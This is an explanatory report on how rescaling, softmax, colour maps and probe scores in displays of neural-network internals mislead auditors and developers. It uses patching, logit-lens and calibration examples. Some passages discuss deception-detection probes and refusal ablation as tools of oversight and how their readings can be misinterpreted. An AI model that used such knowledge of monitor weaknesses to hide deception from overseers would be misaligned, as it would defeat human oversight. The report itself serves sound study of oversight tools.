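# How normalization and scale in displays of AI internals mislead the people who read them

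## From an internal quantity to what a person sees

A neural network turns an input, such as a sentence or a photograph, into an output through a long series of arithmetic steps. In a large model, these steps produce millions of numbers for one short sentence. Interpretability is the field that tries to explain a model's output from these internal numbers. Researchers use its methods, and so do auditors, developers and clinicians who must decide whether to trust a given model. In this report, "overseer" means a person who must make that decision.

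Overseers usually see a display that software has computed from the raw numbers, such as a percentage, a rank, a bar or a coloured picture. The software nearly always rescales the numbers because raw values come in odd units and cover huge ranges. Rescaling also discards information, including some that bears on whether a quantity matters.

### From model to judgement in four steps

A display of a model's internals starts with a raw quantity, a number from inside the model. A normalization rescales that number by a reference, such as the sum or the maximum of the numbers around it. An encoding turns the rescaled value into digits, a rank or a colour. The reader then infers something from the display, usually about which parts of the input or the model matter.

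In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, Cirillo, Amerini and Cavallaro (2026) studied an image classifier fine-tuned to recognise sounds from spectrograms, which are pictures of a sound with time along one axis and frequency along the other. They computed gradients, which measure how much a tiny change at each point of the spectrogram would change the output of the model's sixth layer. They rescaled the gradients to run from 0 to 1, drew them as a map, and inferred that the sixth layer locates acoustic events in the mid-to-high frequencies. Because the rescaling sets the largest gradient to 1 whatever its original size, the map shows where the layer is most sensitive but not how sensitive it is.

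### The raw quantities

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. An activation is a value, or a vector of values, that a component of the model outputs for a given input. In a transformer, the standard design for language models, each token position also has a running vector, which *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the residual stream. This vector is the sum of the token's initial vector and the outputs of all the layers so far, and each layer takes its input from it. Some of those outputs come from attention, which carries information between positions by forming a weighted sum of vectors. The weights are called attention weights.

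After the last layer, one more multiplication produces the logits, a raw score for every token the model could output next. The softmax function exponentiates each logit and divides the result by the sum of all the exponentials, so that the outputs add to one and can serve as probabilities. Image classifiers usually end the same way, with one logit per category.

Other quantities come from tools that researchers attach to a model afterwards. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) defines a probe as a classifier that learns to predict a concept from another model's activations. A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that rewrites an activation vector x as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. It computes strengths h = ReLU(Wx + b), where W and b are learned and ReLU turns negative values into zero. It then rebuilds x from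 h. The list h is longer than x, and a penalty during training keeps most of its entries at zero. Each direction is a sparse feature, and a display shows its entry in h. A saliency map colours parts of an input, such as the pixels of a photograph, by a score for their influence on the output.

### Changing a quantity instead of reading it

All of these numbers come from observing a model as it runs. In an intervention, a researcher changes one of them and measures the effect on the output. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026), a paper on an interpretability tool for non-experts, distinguishes observation, which shows what a model represents, from intervention, which shows what it uses.

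Ablation removes a component's contribution, either by setting its activation to zero or by substituting its average over a dataset. Patching replaces an activation with one from another run. In an example from Lincroft and colleagues, a researcher runs the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in", which the model completes with "Paris", and saves the activations. The researcher then runs "The Colosseum is in", which gives "Rome", and repeats that run with one activation replaced by its saved counterpart from the Eiffel run. If the answer changes to "Paris", that activation was enough to carry the difference between the two prompts. If the answer stays "Rome", the relevant information was elsewhere.

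Cirillo and colleagues patched their sound classifier in the same way, copying activations from a recording of a vacuum cleaner into a run on a recording of rain. Replacing the output of one module in the first block of layers raised the logit for "vacuum cleaner" from 0.002 to 7.753 and reversed the classification. Patching the corresponding modules in the second and third blocks also reversed it. The map of the sixth layer could not have shown this, because it covers only what drives that layer, not the layer's own effects.

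Steering adds a chosen direction v to an activation h, giving h + αv, where the number α sets the strength. Researchers increase α and watch whether the model becomes, for example, more polite or more likely to refuse. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) points out that the outcome of any intervention depends on the replacement value, the metric and the reference data, so interventions are fallible, though still a better standard than appearance.

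### What each normalization throws away

The exact way to describe a normalization is to identify which different lists of values it turns into the same list. *Preprocessing data*, the guide for the common machine-learning library scikit-learn, covers five kinds: division by the sum, by the maximum or by the vector length, min-max rescaling, and transforms based on rank. For example, five components might have raw strengths of 1, 3, 4, 5 and 7. Their sum is 20, and their vector length, the square root of the sum of their squares, is 10.

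| Normalization | Result for 1, 3, 4, 5, 7 | What it discards | Another list with the same result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divide by the sum (20) | 0.05, 0.15, 0.20, 0.25, 0.35 | Overall size | 100, 300, 400, 500, 700 |
| Divide by the maximum (7) | 0.14, 0.43, 0.57, 0.71, 1 | Overall size | 100, 300, 400, 500, 700 |
| Divide by the length (10) | 0.1, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.7 | Overall size | 100, 300, 400, 500, 700 |
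| Min-max: subtract the minimum (1), divide by the range (6) | 0, 0.33, 0.50, 0.67, 1 | Overall size and starting level | 1001, 1003, 1004, 1005, 1007 |
| Rank | 5th, 4th, 3rd, 2nd, 1st | Everything except order | 1, 3, 4, 5, 87 |

For positive numbers, all three divisions remove any common factor, so a list and a copy with every value multiplied by 100 look the same afterward. (Where values can be negative, the software divides by the sum or maximum of their absolute values.) The divisions differ in which quantity they hold fixed. Dividing by the sum turns every value into a share of the total, so a component can shrink on the display because another one grew. If the 7 in the list becomes 87, the component with strength 5 falls from 0.25 to 0.05, even though its strength is still 5.

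Min-max rescaling also discards the starting level. The values 1001 to 1007 differ from one another by less than one per cent. If each is divided by their sum, all five round to 0.20, and an overseer would see five equal components. Min-max rescaling spreads them from 0 to 1, exactly as it does the original list, whose largest value is seven times its smallest. The choice between these two routine functions therefore determines whether the chart shows one component clearly ahead of the rest.

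A reader who knows the reference values can undo a division or a min-max rescaling, so a colour bar labelled in the original units is useful. A ranking can't be undone, because it keeps only the order of the values. If the second-highest value is 5, the highest could be 7 or 87. The scikit-learn guide warns that rank transforms distort distances.

### Digits, ranks and colours

Turning the values into colours involves further choices. *Colormap Normalization*, a tutorial for the widely used plotting library Matplotlib, describes how the software maps the data to the interval from 0 to 1 and then looks up a colour for each result. Unless the programmer sets limits, Matplotlib uses the minimum and maximum of each input as the ends of the scale, so two heatmaps side by side can use the same dark red for 7 and for 1007. If the programmer sets limits and turns on clipping, values outside them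 take the colour of the nearest limit, and the tutorial warns that readers may misinterpret the data as a result.

Even when the limits of a colour scale are not misleading, its shape affects what a reader can see. The tutorial plots a surface with a low hump and a spike about fifty times as high. Only the spike is visible on a linear colour scale, but both appear when the same data is plotted on a logarithmic one.

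Digits can mislead even though they look neutral, because the number of decimals on a screen usually comes from a formatting setting, not from how well anyone has measured the value. Researchers also have to choose which number to print. The logit lens applies a model's final output step to its intermediate layers so that each can be read as tokens. Its heatmaps conventionally show the top token and one number in every cell. Lincroft and colleagues list probability, rank and entropy (a measure of how spread out the probabilities are) as the usual candidates for that number.

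### Three errors, and two faults of another kind

False precision is the impression that a displayed value is more exact or better founded than it is. Suppose an auditor compares two versions of a loan model by a score for how heavily each relies on the applicant's postcode. The screen shows 0.8731 for one and 0.8694 for the other, and the auditor approves the version with the lower score. Repeating the measurement on a fresh sample of applications moves either score by about 0.05. The computer calculated both scores correctly, but the difference between them is too small to show which version relies less on the postcode.

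False negligibility is the impression that a quantity does not matter because it is small on the display. Suppose a developer charts the strengths of five components of a language model as it responds to a dangerous request. The strengths are 1, 3, 4, 5 and 87, drawn as shares of the total, so the component at 5 looks tiny and the developer skips it. Ablating that component would have made the model comply instead of refusing, while ablating the one at 87 would have changed nothing, because it is equally strong on every request.

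The bar at 87 in the same chart would produce false prominence, the impression that a quantity matters because it is large on the display. False prominence also arises when none of the underlying values is large. Suppose a clinician sees one corner glowing red on a saliency map of a chest X-ray. The scores across the whole image run only from 0.0010 to 0.0011, but min-max rescaling has stretched that difference over the full range of colours. Covering the corner does not change the model's diagnosis.

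Better scaling would have helped all three of these people, but it can't fix a measurement that was wrong before it was displayed. Sharkey and colleagues cite experiments in which some gradient-based methods gave attributions that depended neither on the model nor on the process that generated the data. A picture of such scores is uninformative on any scale. Scaling also can't fix a failure of judgement or procedure, in which an overseer reads a sound figure correctly and then disregards it. A clinician might, for example, know that a 40 per cent risk is well supported and still send the patient home out of habit.

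### The central argument

The case that rescaled displays can mislead runs as follows:

1. Readers take the size of something on a display as a sign of its importance.
2. A part of a model is important for an output to the extent that changing the part changes the output.
3. Displayed size and the effect of a change can diverge.
4. Readers can therefore come away wrong about what matters.

The later sections test each premise, using different kinds of evidence. Only studies of people can show whether people equate size with importance. Lincroft and colleagues cite earlier work in which users interpreted highlighted regions as causal even though the model did not rely on them. In their own workshop, ten of thirteen philosophy graduate students rated themselves "not at all" or "slightly" familiar with heatmaps, so a designer cannot assume that readers know even the conventions of the format.

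The premise about importance is partly a choice of definition. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, defend it with the example of refusal. If a probe can detect from a layer's activations that a model is about to refuse a request, that information is present in the layer. But an earlier layer might encode another concept that affects both those activations and the refusal. Only an intervention can distinguish this from a case where the information the probe detects causes the refusal. Specialists also blur this distinction. Joshi and colleagues collected 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers and found that roughly half could be read as stronger than their evidence. They attribute this to the field's unsettled vocabulary and do not call the findings unreliable.

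One reasonable objection to the definition is that an overseer who wants an alarm may not need causes. Sharkey and colleagues note that a method that cannot separate features that recognise deception from mechanisms that produce it could still be useful, because it flags both. That is a fair defence of using correlational displays as alarms, but it doesn't justify reading the strength of an alarm as the size of a cause.

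The size of a feature's activation is often a decent guide to how much the feature affects the output. *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (2026) reports 303 ablations of sparse features at one layer of Pythia-410M, a small open language model. The rank correlation between activation size and the measured change in the output probabilities was 0.896, where 1 would mean identical order. A prediction that also accounted for sensitivity reached 0.997. It used the formula ½ΔhᵀGΔh, where Δh is the change in the activation and G describes how strongly the output responds to changes in each direction. Two changes of equal length can have very different effects if G is large along one and small along the other, and a display of size alone doesn't show this difference.

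Hoang and Chatterjee (2026) warn in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* that features with clear descriptions may have weak or unexpected effects. When they removed the same feature in different contexts, few features had a consistent effect in a single direction. Lincroft and colleagues found a similar mismatch with the logit lens, which ranks "France" first and "Paris" third for the layer-20 state at the word "Tower" in their Eiffel prompt. An overseer relying on the top-ranked word would have expected "France" when they copied that state into the prompt "The Colosseum is in the city of", but the model's answer changed from "Rome" to "Paris".

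## Output probabilities: why 0.01% and 99% both hide information

The percentage beside a model's answer comes from softmax, which rescales the model's logits into probabilities. Because of this rescaling, the same change inside a model can move the percentage by half a point on one prompt and by 48 points on another.

### How softmax turns logits into percentages

Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, write the function as

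qᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

where zᵢ is the logit of option i, qᵢ is its probability, and T is a number called the temperature, normally 1. Suppose three options have logits of 2, 1 and 0. Their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11, so the probabilities are 66.5%, 24.5% and 9.0%.

Adding 100 to all three logits doesn't change the probabilities, because every exponential grows by the same factor, which cancels in the division. Only the differences between logits affect the output, so a single logit has no meaning by itself.

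Multiplying the logits does change the output probabilities. Tripling logits of 2, 1 and 0 to 6, 3 and 0 raises the leading option from about 67% to 95.0%, while the other two fall to 4.7% and 0.2%. Setting the temperature T to one third has the same effect, so temperature changes how confident the percentages look without changing the ranking.

### Equal pushes, unequal percentages

With only two options, the probability p of one of them depends on a single number, the difference d between its logit and the other's:

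p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵈ)

The odds, p/(1 − p), equal eᵈ. Adding 4 to the logit therefore multiplies the odds by e⁴, about 54.6, whatever the logit's starting value.

| Probability before | Logit difference before | Probability after a push of +4 | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | −9.21 | 0.54% | 0.53 |
| 50% | 0 | 98.2% | 48.2 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 99.98% | 0.98 |

The slope of p with respect to d is e⁻ᵈ/(1 + e⁻ᵈ)², which simplifies to p(1 − p). It is close to zero when p is near 0 or 1. The slope is 0.25 at 50%, 0.0099 at 99% and 0.0001 at 0.01%, so a small change in d moves a 50% probability about 25 times as far as a 99% one and 2,500 times as far as a 0.01% one. With more than two options, the same formula gives the slope of an option's probability with respect to its own logit.

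At the top of the scale, a step from 99% to 99.98% cuts the chance of the other option from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 5,400, though the change in percentage looks trivial. Starting from the bottom, three pushes of +4 take an option from 0.01% to 0.54%, then to 23%, then to 94%. An overseer watching the percentage would conclude that the first push did almost nothing and that the third caused most of the increase, though all three were identical.

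### A token that starts at 0.07%

The post *Do we need sparsity afterall?* gives an example from about twenty hours of exploratory work on Gemma-2-2B, a small open language model. Given the prompt "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model assigned 33.5% to "Austin" and 0.07% to "Sacramento", which ranked 76th. The experimenter then patched in activations from a run in which the prompt mentioned San Francisco instead of Dallas. Sacramento's logit rose by 5.7 and its probability reached 15.4%. Austin's logit barely moved, so its lead over Sacramento shrank from 6.15 logits to 0.43.

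The post's summary attributes this effect to a single neuron. The full post describes a patch of several neurons in layer 19, at several token positions, with one neuron accounting for roughly 70 to 80% of the predicted effect.

Half of that logit increase would have been easy to overlook. With the other logits fixed, raising Sacramento's logit by 2.85 takes its probability from 0.07% to about 1.2%. An overseer who saw that result as a percentage would probably conclude that the patched neurons had no effect. This would be false negligibility, because a second increase of the same size adds more than ten percentage points. The experiment covers one pair of prompts, so it can't show how often a change in one layer makes such an unlikely token plausible again.

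### Choosing a metric for patching

Researchers who patch a model usually measure how much the output changed using the probability of the right answer or the logit difference, which is the right answer's logit minus a wrong answer's.

In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) compared the two on GPT-2 small. They used sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", which the model should complete with "Mary". They corrupted each sentence by changing the second "John" to "Mary", then restored the original outputs of the attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention layer, one head at a time. Earlier work had identified two heads that push against the right answer, so restoring either should make "Mary" less likely.

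In the corrupted runs, "Mary" had an average probability of only 0.03, so no head could lower it by more than that. Zhang and Nanda counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average, which here required a drop of 0.027. Using probability, they missed one of the two harmful heads, which scored −0.022, but they detected both using logit difference. When they replaced all the names with unrelated ones, the starting probability fell to 0.0005. They then detected neither harmful head using probability, but still detected both using logit difference.

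The metric can also change which part of a prompt seems to matter. Zhang and Nanda corrupted factual prompts such as "The Eiffel Tower is in" by swapping in a different landmark, then restored GPT-2 XL's activations at different tokens of the subject. The total effect at the subject's last token was 4.33 times the effect at its middle tokens when measured by probability, but only 1.22 times when measured by logit difference. When they corrupted the prompts with random noise instead, the ratios were 1.74 and 0.77, so the last token had the larger effect by probability and the middle tokens had the larger effect by logit difference.

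*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives a mechanical reason for preferring logit difference. The residual stream is a sum, so what each component adds to it is roughly an addition to the logit difference. In the paper's example, a component always subtracts 1 from the logit of any name that has appeared twice. When that name is John, Mary's lead over John grows by 1, so the component's effect measured in logit difference is always 1. Its effect on probability depends on what the rest of the model is doing, and the paper notes that adding 2 logits can raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40. Logit difference also ignores components that raise all names equally, which are irrelevant to the choice between Mary and John.

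There is also a good case for using probability, because a logit difference can grow when the right answer improves or when the wrong one gets worse, and a patch that simply breaks the model does the latter. Suppose a corrupted run gives "Rome" a logit of 15, "Paris" 9, and each of 50,000 other tokens 0. Rome then has a probability of about 98% and Paris 0.24%. Now suppose a patch breaks the model so that every token gets the same logit. The logit difference between Paris and Rome rises from −6 to 0, which looks like a recovery of the right answer, but the probability of Paris falls to 0.002%, which doesn't.

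Log probability is a compromise. Its slope against the logit is 1 − p, so it responds to changes in an unlikely answer's logit and flattens only when the answer is nearly certain. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend computing several metrics and checking the individual logits, and they trust logit difference most when the metrics disagree. Zhang and Nanda advise against using probability in general.

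Researchers often normalize even logit difference before reporting it. Zhang and Nanda divide each effect by the gap between the clean and corrupted runs, so that 0 means no recovery and 1 means full recovery. A score of 0.5 may then mean a recovery of 5 logits from a gap of 10, or of 0.1 from a gap of 0.2.

### Reading the middle layers as predictions

The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist introduced the logit lens, which reads a model's middle layers as next-token predictions, in the 2020 post *interpreting GPT*. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, write it as

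LogitLens(h) = LayerNorm(h) · W

where h is the residual stream after some layer, W is the matrix that produces the logits, and LayerNorm is a rescaling that the model itself applies just before W. The formula treats all later layers as if they added nothing. LayerNorm removes the overall size of h, so a state and a copy ten times as long give the same predictions, although an addition of fixed size by a later layer would disturb the shorter one much more.

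The result is a full probability distribution for every layer and token, but a heatmap cell has room for about one word and one shade. Whichever quantity the shade represents, it leaves out other information about the distribution.

Suppose the designer shades each cell by probability, and the probability of the eventual answer rises from one in a million to one in a thousand over ten layers. Its odds have grown about a thousandfold, a gain of 6.9 logits, but all ten cells look the same as a cell at zero. Readers can then mistake the first layer with a visibly darker cell for the layer where the model computed the answer.

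The first heatmaps in *interpreting GPT* take their colours from the logit of the top guess. This avoids the flattening of probabilities near 0% and 100%, but a logit has no fixed zero. Two cells whose top guess has a logit of 12 get the same colour, even if the runner-up has a logit of 11.9 in one, which is a near tie, and 2 in the other, which is near certainty.

Rank removes the arbitrary zero but keeps only the order of the options, so the second-place option may have a probability of 49% or 0.1%. Heimersheim and Nanda plot several metrics for a patching experiment on GPT-2 medium, and the rank of the right answer jumps near layer 15, where its logit passes those of the last competing options. The rank line doesn't show the other changes in the logit. A developer reading only that line might attribute to layer 15 an effect that many layers produced together.

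The post also maps how far each layer's predicted probability distribution is from the final one, measured by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. The author capped the colour scale at 30 to make smaller differences visible, and noted that the largest values were much higher.

However it is shaded, a lens percentage is not a reliable measure of what the model "believes" at that layer. Belrose and colleagues compared the average probability the lens gives each token with the average the final layer gives it. In most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, the two distributions differed by about 4 to 5 bits. For comparison, the outputs of Pythia 160M and the much larger Pythia 12B differ by 0.0068 bits. The bias is systematic, so anyone who knew its direction could bet against the lens and profit indefinitely, which should not be possible against a rational agent's beliefs. For BLOOM and OPT 125M, two other language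 models, the lens's top token in more than half the layers was often the input token.

Belrose and colleagues correct for this with the tuned lens, which applies a small fitted linear adjustment to each layer before W, and found much less bias. Lincroft and colleagues still kept the raw version in their tool for non-experts. Fitted lenses, including the newer Jacobian lens, must be fitted separately for every model and add a step that the model does not perform.

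### What the unlikely options carry

Percentages near zero can also contain information beyond which answer is most likely. Hinton and colleagues made this point about distillation, in which a small model learns to copy a larger one's output probabilities. A classifier may give a photograph of a BMW only a tiny chance of being a garbage truck, but still a many times greater chance than of being a carrot. Likewise, one handwritten 2 might have a probability of 10⁻⁶ of being a 3 and 10⁻⁹ of being a 7, and another 2 the reverse. Rounded to two decimal places, all four probabilities appear as 0.00%, which hides the fact that the first 2 looks more like a 3 and the second more like a 7.

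Hinton and colleagues made such differences usable by raising the temperature. At a temperature of 20, a ratio of 1,000 to 1 between two probabilities becomes about 1.4 to 1, and the small model can learn from both. A small network trained on handwritten digits in the ordinary way made 146 test errors. The same network made 74 when it also learned to match a large network's softened probabilities, close to the large network's 67.

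They then removed every 3 from the small network's training images. After they raised its built-in score for the digit 3 by an amount chosen to give the best test results, the small network recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test set. It had learned what a 3 looks like from the probabilities the large network assigned to "3" on pictures of other digits.

Recent work finds the same in much larger models. *Distillation of Large Language Models via Concrete Score Matching* (2025) reports that a large model's logits contain rich information about the whole vocabulary and that softmax loses much of it. In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) measured what information the lower-ranked logits hold in models that take both images and text. They showed each model a picture of simple coloured shapes and asked for a one-word answer to whether a particular object was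 in it. They then trained probes to recover other facts about the object from the logits alone.

For Qwen3-VL, probes given only the top two logits, in practice those for "yes" and "no", identified the object's colour with 16% accuracy, compared with 12% for guessing. Probes given the top few dozen logits reached 84%, about the same as probes on the best layer of the residual stream (83%). The probes could recover such properties even when the question had not mentioned them. Two other models showed a similar pattern. An overseer who sees only "yes: 98%" would have no reason to suspect that the same list of scores encodes the object's colour. In a real photograph, the leaked detail could be private.

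The logits contain that information, but Fedzechkina and colleagues found that these properties do not in practice change the probability of "yes". The information is also unevenly spread. The Qwen3-VL probes dropped to chance accuracy when given several hundred logits, perhaps because they had too little training data for so many inputs. Hinton and colleagues had warned that very negative logits could be noisy because ordinary training barely constrains them. *Distillation Traps and Guards* (2026) describes the practical consequence, which is that many tiny mismatches among unlikely tokens can add up and swamp the signal from the tokens that matter for the task. Printing more decimal places for every token would therefore expose some real structure along with a lot of noise.

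### Confidence without foundation

The opposite error is false precision, and its simplest source is temperature. Two options whose logits differ by 2 have probabilities of 88% and 12% at a temperature of 1. The more likely option has a probability of 98% at a temperature of 0.5 and 73% at a temperature of 2. The model and the input are the same in all three cases, so readers can't interpret the probability unless the display includes the temperature.

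An unfamiliar input can have the same effect as a low temperature. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) studied this effect in networks built from ReLU units in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*. Such a network divides the space of possible inputs into regions and computes a linear function within each. An input that moves in a straight line away from the training data eventually enters a region it never leaves, where the differences between logits nearly always grow in proportion to distance. If a difference of 2 grows to 20, 88% becomes 99.9999998%, even though the input is no more familiar. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) points out that confidence cannot grow without bound for images, because pixel values have a fixed range and an image cannot move arbitrarily far away.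 Hein and colleagues also showed that a special training method greatly reduces the problem for images.

For familiar inputs, how far a reader can trust a percentage depends on the model's calibration. When a well-calibrated model gives answers at 80% confidence, about 80% of them are right. Researchers usually summarize calibration with the expected calibration error. *Probability is Not Enough* (2026) defines it by sorting answers into equal-width bins by confidence and measuring the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin. If the answers in one bin average 95% confidence and 80% of them are right, the gap is 15 points. Even an error of zero shows only that the averages match, so it gives no reason to trust the difference between 97.31% and 97.94% on two particular answers.

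Language models that have only been pretrained to predict text often do well on this test. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) examined models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters and pooled differently worded answers with the same meaning. Pretrained models, including some with under a billion parameters, were well calibrated when they answered immediately. They became underconfident when they reasoned before answering mathematics questions.

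Training a pretrained model to follow instructions tends to make its calibration worse. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) compared pretrained and instruction-tuned versions of six open models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. The tuned versions, which are the kind most people use, answered more questions correctly, but their token probabilities matched their accuracy less well.

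The wording of a question also affects the answer. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) tested the Llama 2 pretrained model and its chat version on paraphrases of the same questions. Differences between paraphrases accounted for a larger share of the variation in the chat model's answers than in the pretrained model's. A percentage from a single phrasing doesn't show that variation, much as the postcode scores in the loan example didn't show the variation between samples.

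Some multiple-choice displays normalize the probabilities again. In its calibration tests, *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (2026) rescales the probabilities of the answer labels so that they add to one. If a model gives A, B, C and D probabilities of 6%, 2%, 1% and 1%, the rescaled figure for A is 60%, and the reader no longer sees that the model put 90% on tokens that were not labels. The rescaling is sensible for comparing the four options, provided the display also shows their original total.

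A percentage that a model writes in its answer is yet another quantity. Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, steered Mistral-7B along a direction associated with high stated confidence. On mathematics questions, the model's average stated confidence moved from 65% to either 23% or 99%, depending on the sign and strength of the steering. In the models they studied, this direction was almost unrelated to the one that tracked whether the model would answer correctly.

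### Betting on an answer and tracing its cause

A calibrated percentage is the right display for an overseer deciding whether to act on an answer. If the answer has probability p of being correct, and acting on it gains G when it is correct and loses L when it is wrong, then acting produces a net gain on average when p × G exceeds (1 − p) × L. When L is 99 times G, the threshold is 99%. The calculation uses the logits only to get p, and it doesn't depend on how the model arrived at them.

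The percentage has to refer to the right event, though. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the chance that a particular response is correct from the chance that the model solves the question on a new attempt. The paper tests how well each predicts success within 64 attempts on a set of mathematics problems. For Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, perfect knowledge of whether one response was correct gave a mean squared error of 0.080, compared with 0.015 for an imperfect estimate of the model's general success rate on each question.

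Probabilities near 0% or 100% also need more digits than most displays provide. If one model produces a harmful reply with a probability of 0.01% and another with a probability of 0.54%, a million requests to each will produce about 100 harmful replies from the first and about 5,400 from the second. A display rounded to whole percentages shows these probabilities as 0% and 1%.

Percentage points can mislead a reader who is tracing causes, because they do not add up across components. Suppose an answer starts at 0.01% and two components each raise its logit by 4, which brings it to 23%. Ablating either component takes it back to 0.54%, a loss of about 22.4 points. The two losses sum to nearly 45 points, though the answer rose by only 23. In logits, each component accounts for 4 of the total increase of 8.

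## Probe scores: what a reading of 0.97 does and does not say

A probe's output usually looks like a probability, because the last step in computing it is the two-option softmax formula. In the most common design, logistic regression, the probe multiplies each entry of an activation vector h by a learned weight, adds up the products and a constant b, and squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1:

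s = w · h + b

p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ)

The raw score s has the same role as the difference between two logits in softmax. A reading of p = 0.97 corresponds to s = 3.48.

Suppose a developer trains a probe to detect deception, and the screen shows a score of 0.97 beside one of a language model's replies. The developer could take this to mean that the reply is more suspicious than most others, that it has a 97% chance of being deceptive, or that the model used an internal representation of deception to write it. A ranking test can support the first reading and a calibration test can support the second, but only an intervention can support the third. Many probes do well on the ranking test and badly on the other two.

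### How the length of the weights sets the reading

The weight vector w has a direction and a length. If the developer multiplies w and b by five, every raw score also grows fivefold, and the readings change a great deal:

| Raw score before | Reading before | Reading after multiplying the weights by 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.55 | 0.73 |
| 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.92 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.993 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.99995 |

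Rescaling a probe's weights leaves the cases in the same order. It also leaves every decision made at a cut-off of 0.5 unchanged, because no raw score changes sign. But a reading of 0.97 would have been 0.85 with weights half as long and 0.999 with weights twice as long. The number therefore means little until the reader knows what set the length of the weights, which is often an incidental detail of the training.

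A toy example shows how this happens. Training adjusts the weights to minimize a loss, which for each example is ln(1 + e⁻ᵐ), where m is the size of the raw score, made negative if the score falls on the wrong side of zero. Suppose ten examples all lie at distance 1 from the boundary, so that m is either c or −c, where c is the length of the weights. If the probe gets nine right and one wrong, the total loss is lowest at c = 2.2, where the probe's confidence in each answer is 0.9, equal to its accuracy. The one mistake keeps the weights from growing further, because its loss increases with c.

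Without the mistake, the loss per example is 0.31 at c = 1, 0.007 at c = 5 and 0.00005 at c = 10. It keeps falling as c rises, so there is no best value of c. Training longer on the same ten examples therefore raises the confidence. If the developer starts at c = 0 and uses plain gradient descent with a step size of 1, the confidence is about 0.99 after a hundred steps and 0.9999 after ten thousand.

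### Why perfect separation is common

Statisticians call data separable when some flat boundary puts every example on its correct side. Candès and Sur (2018), in *The Phase Transition for the Existence of the Maximum Likelihood Estimate*, recall the standard theorem that unregularized logistic regression has finite best weights only if the two classes overlap. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that on separable data the direction of the weights converges, very slowly, to the boundary that leaves the widest gap between the classes. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, describes the late stage of such training as a growth in length with a slow rotation towards that boundary. Further training may therefore still improve the direction while the length grows without limit.

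Separable data are normal in high dimensions. Candès and Sur start from a result by Thomas Cover about labels assigned by coin flip. In large datasets, a flat boundary will almost certainly separate even these labels once the number of dimensions exceeds half the number of examples. An activation vector in Llama-3.3-70B, a large open language model, has 8,192 entries, so a probe on it could perfectly fit about 16,000 examples labelled at random. Unequal class sizes make separation easier. When 90% of the random labels are the same, the required ratio of dimensions to examples drops from 0.5 to 0.255, which raises the figure to about 32,000 examples. A real connection between the data and the labels also lowers the ratio.

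The theorem assumes normally distributed inputs, which activations are not, so these figures are only a guide. But many probes have so few training examples that the assumption hardly matters. With more dimensions than examples, a linear probe can fit any labelling unless some of the activation vectors are exact combinations of others. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), for example, trained probes for Llama-3.3-70B on about 8,000 synthetic examples in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*.

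More data makes the weights finite, but they can still be too large. In *A Modern Maximum-Likelihood Theory for High-dimensional Logistic Regression*, Sur and Candès (2018) simulated 4,000 examples with 800 variables. Practitioners often treat that ratio, five examples per variable, as reasonably safe, but the fitted weights were about 1.5 times too large. This inflation alone would turn a true probability of 0.91 into a reading of 0.97, and random error in the individual weights adds scatter.

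Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021), in *Don't Just Blame Over-parametrization for Over-confidence*, showed that unregularized logistic regression is overconfident at every level between 0.5 and 1, even in the most favourable case. In that case, a logistic formula generated the data and examples far outnumber dimensions. The overconfidence is roughly proportional to the number of dimensions divided by the number of examples, so doubling the data roughly halves it. For an activation with 8,192 entries, a hundred examples per dimension would mean labelling about 819,000 examples. Not all classifiers are consistently overconfident, and Bai and colleagues constructed one that is underconfident over part of its range.

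Developers have two standard remedies. The first, regularization, adds a penalty for large weights to the training loss. Training on separable data then has a finite solution, but the solution depends on the strength of the penalty. In the toy example with no mistakes, a penalty of 0.05c² stops training at a confidence of 0.84, and a penalty of 0.0005c² stops it at 0.995. Developers usually choose the strength that gives the best accuracy, but Bai and colleagues point out that it may not give the best calibration.

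The second remedy is to adjust the probe's scale after training. In temperature scaling, the developer picks the temperature at which the readings best match the outcomes on labelled examples not used in training. This corrects the readings on average, but *Theoretical characterization of uncertainty in high-dimensional linear classification* (2022) calls such recalibration only a very partial fix for individual cases.

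### Good rankings, wrong probabilities

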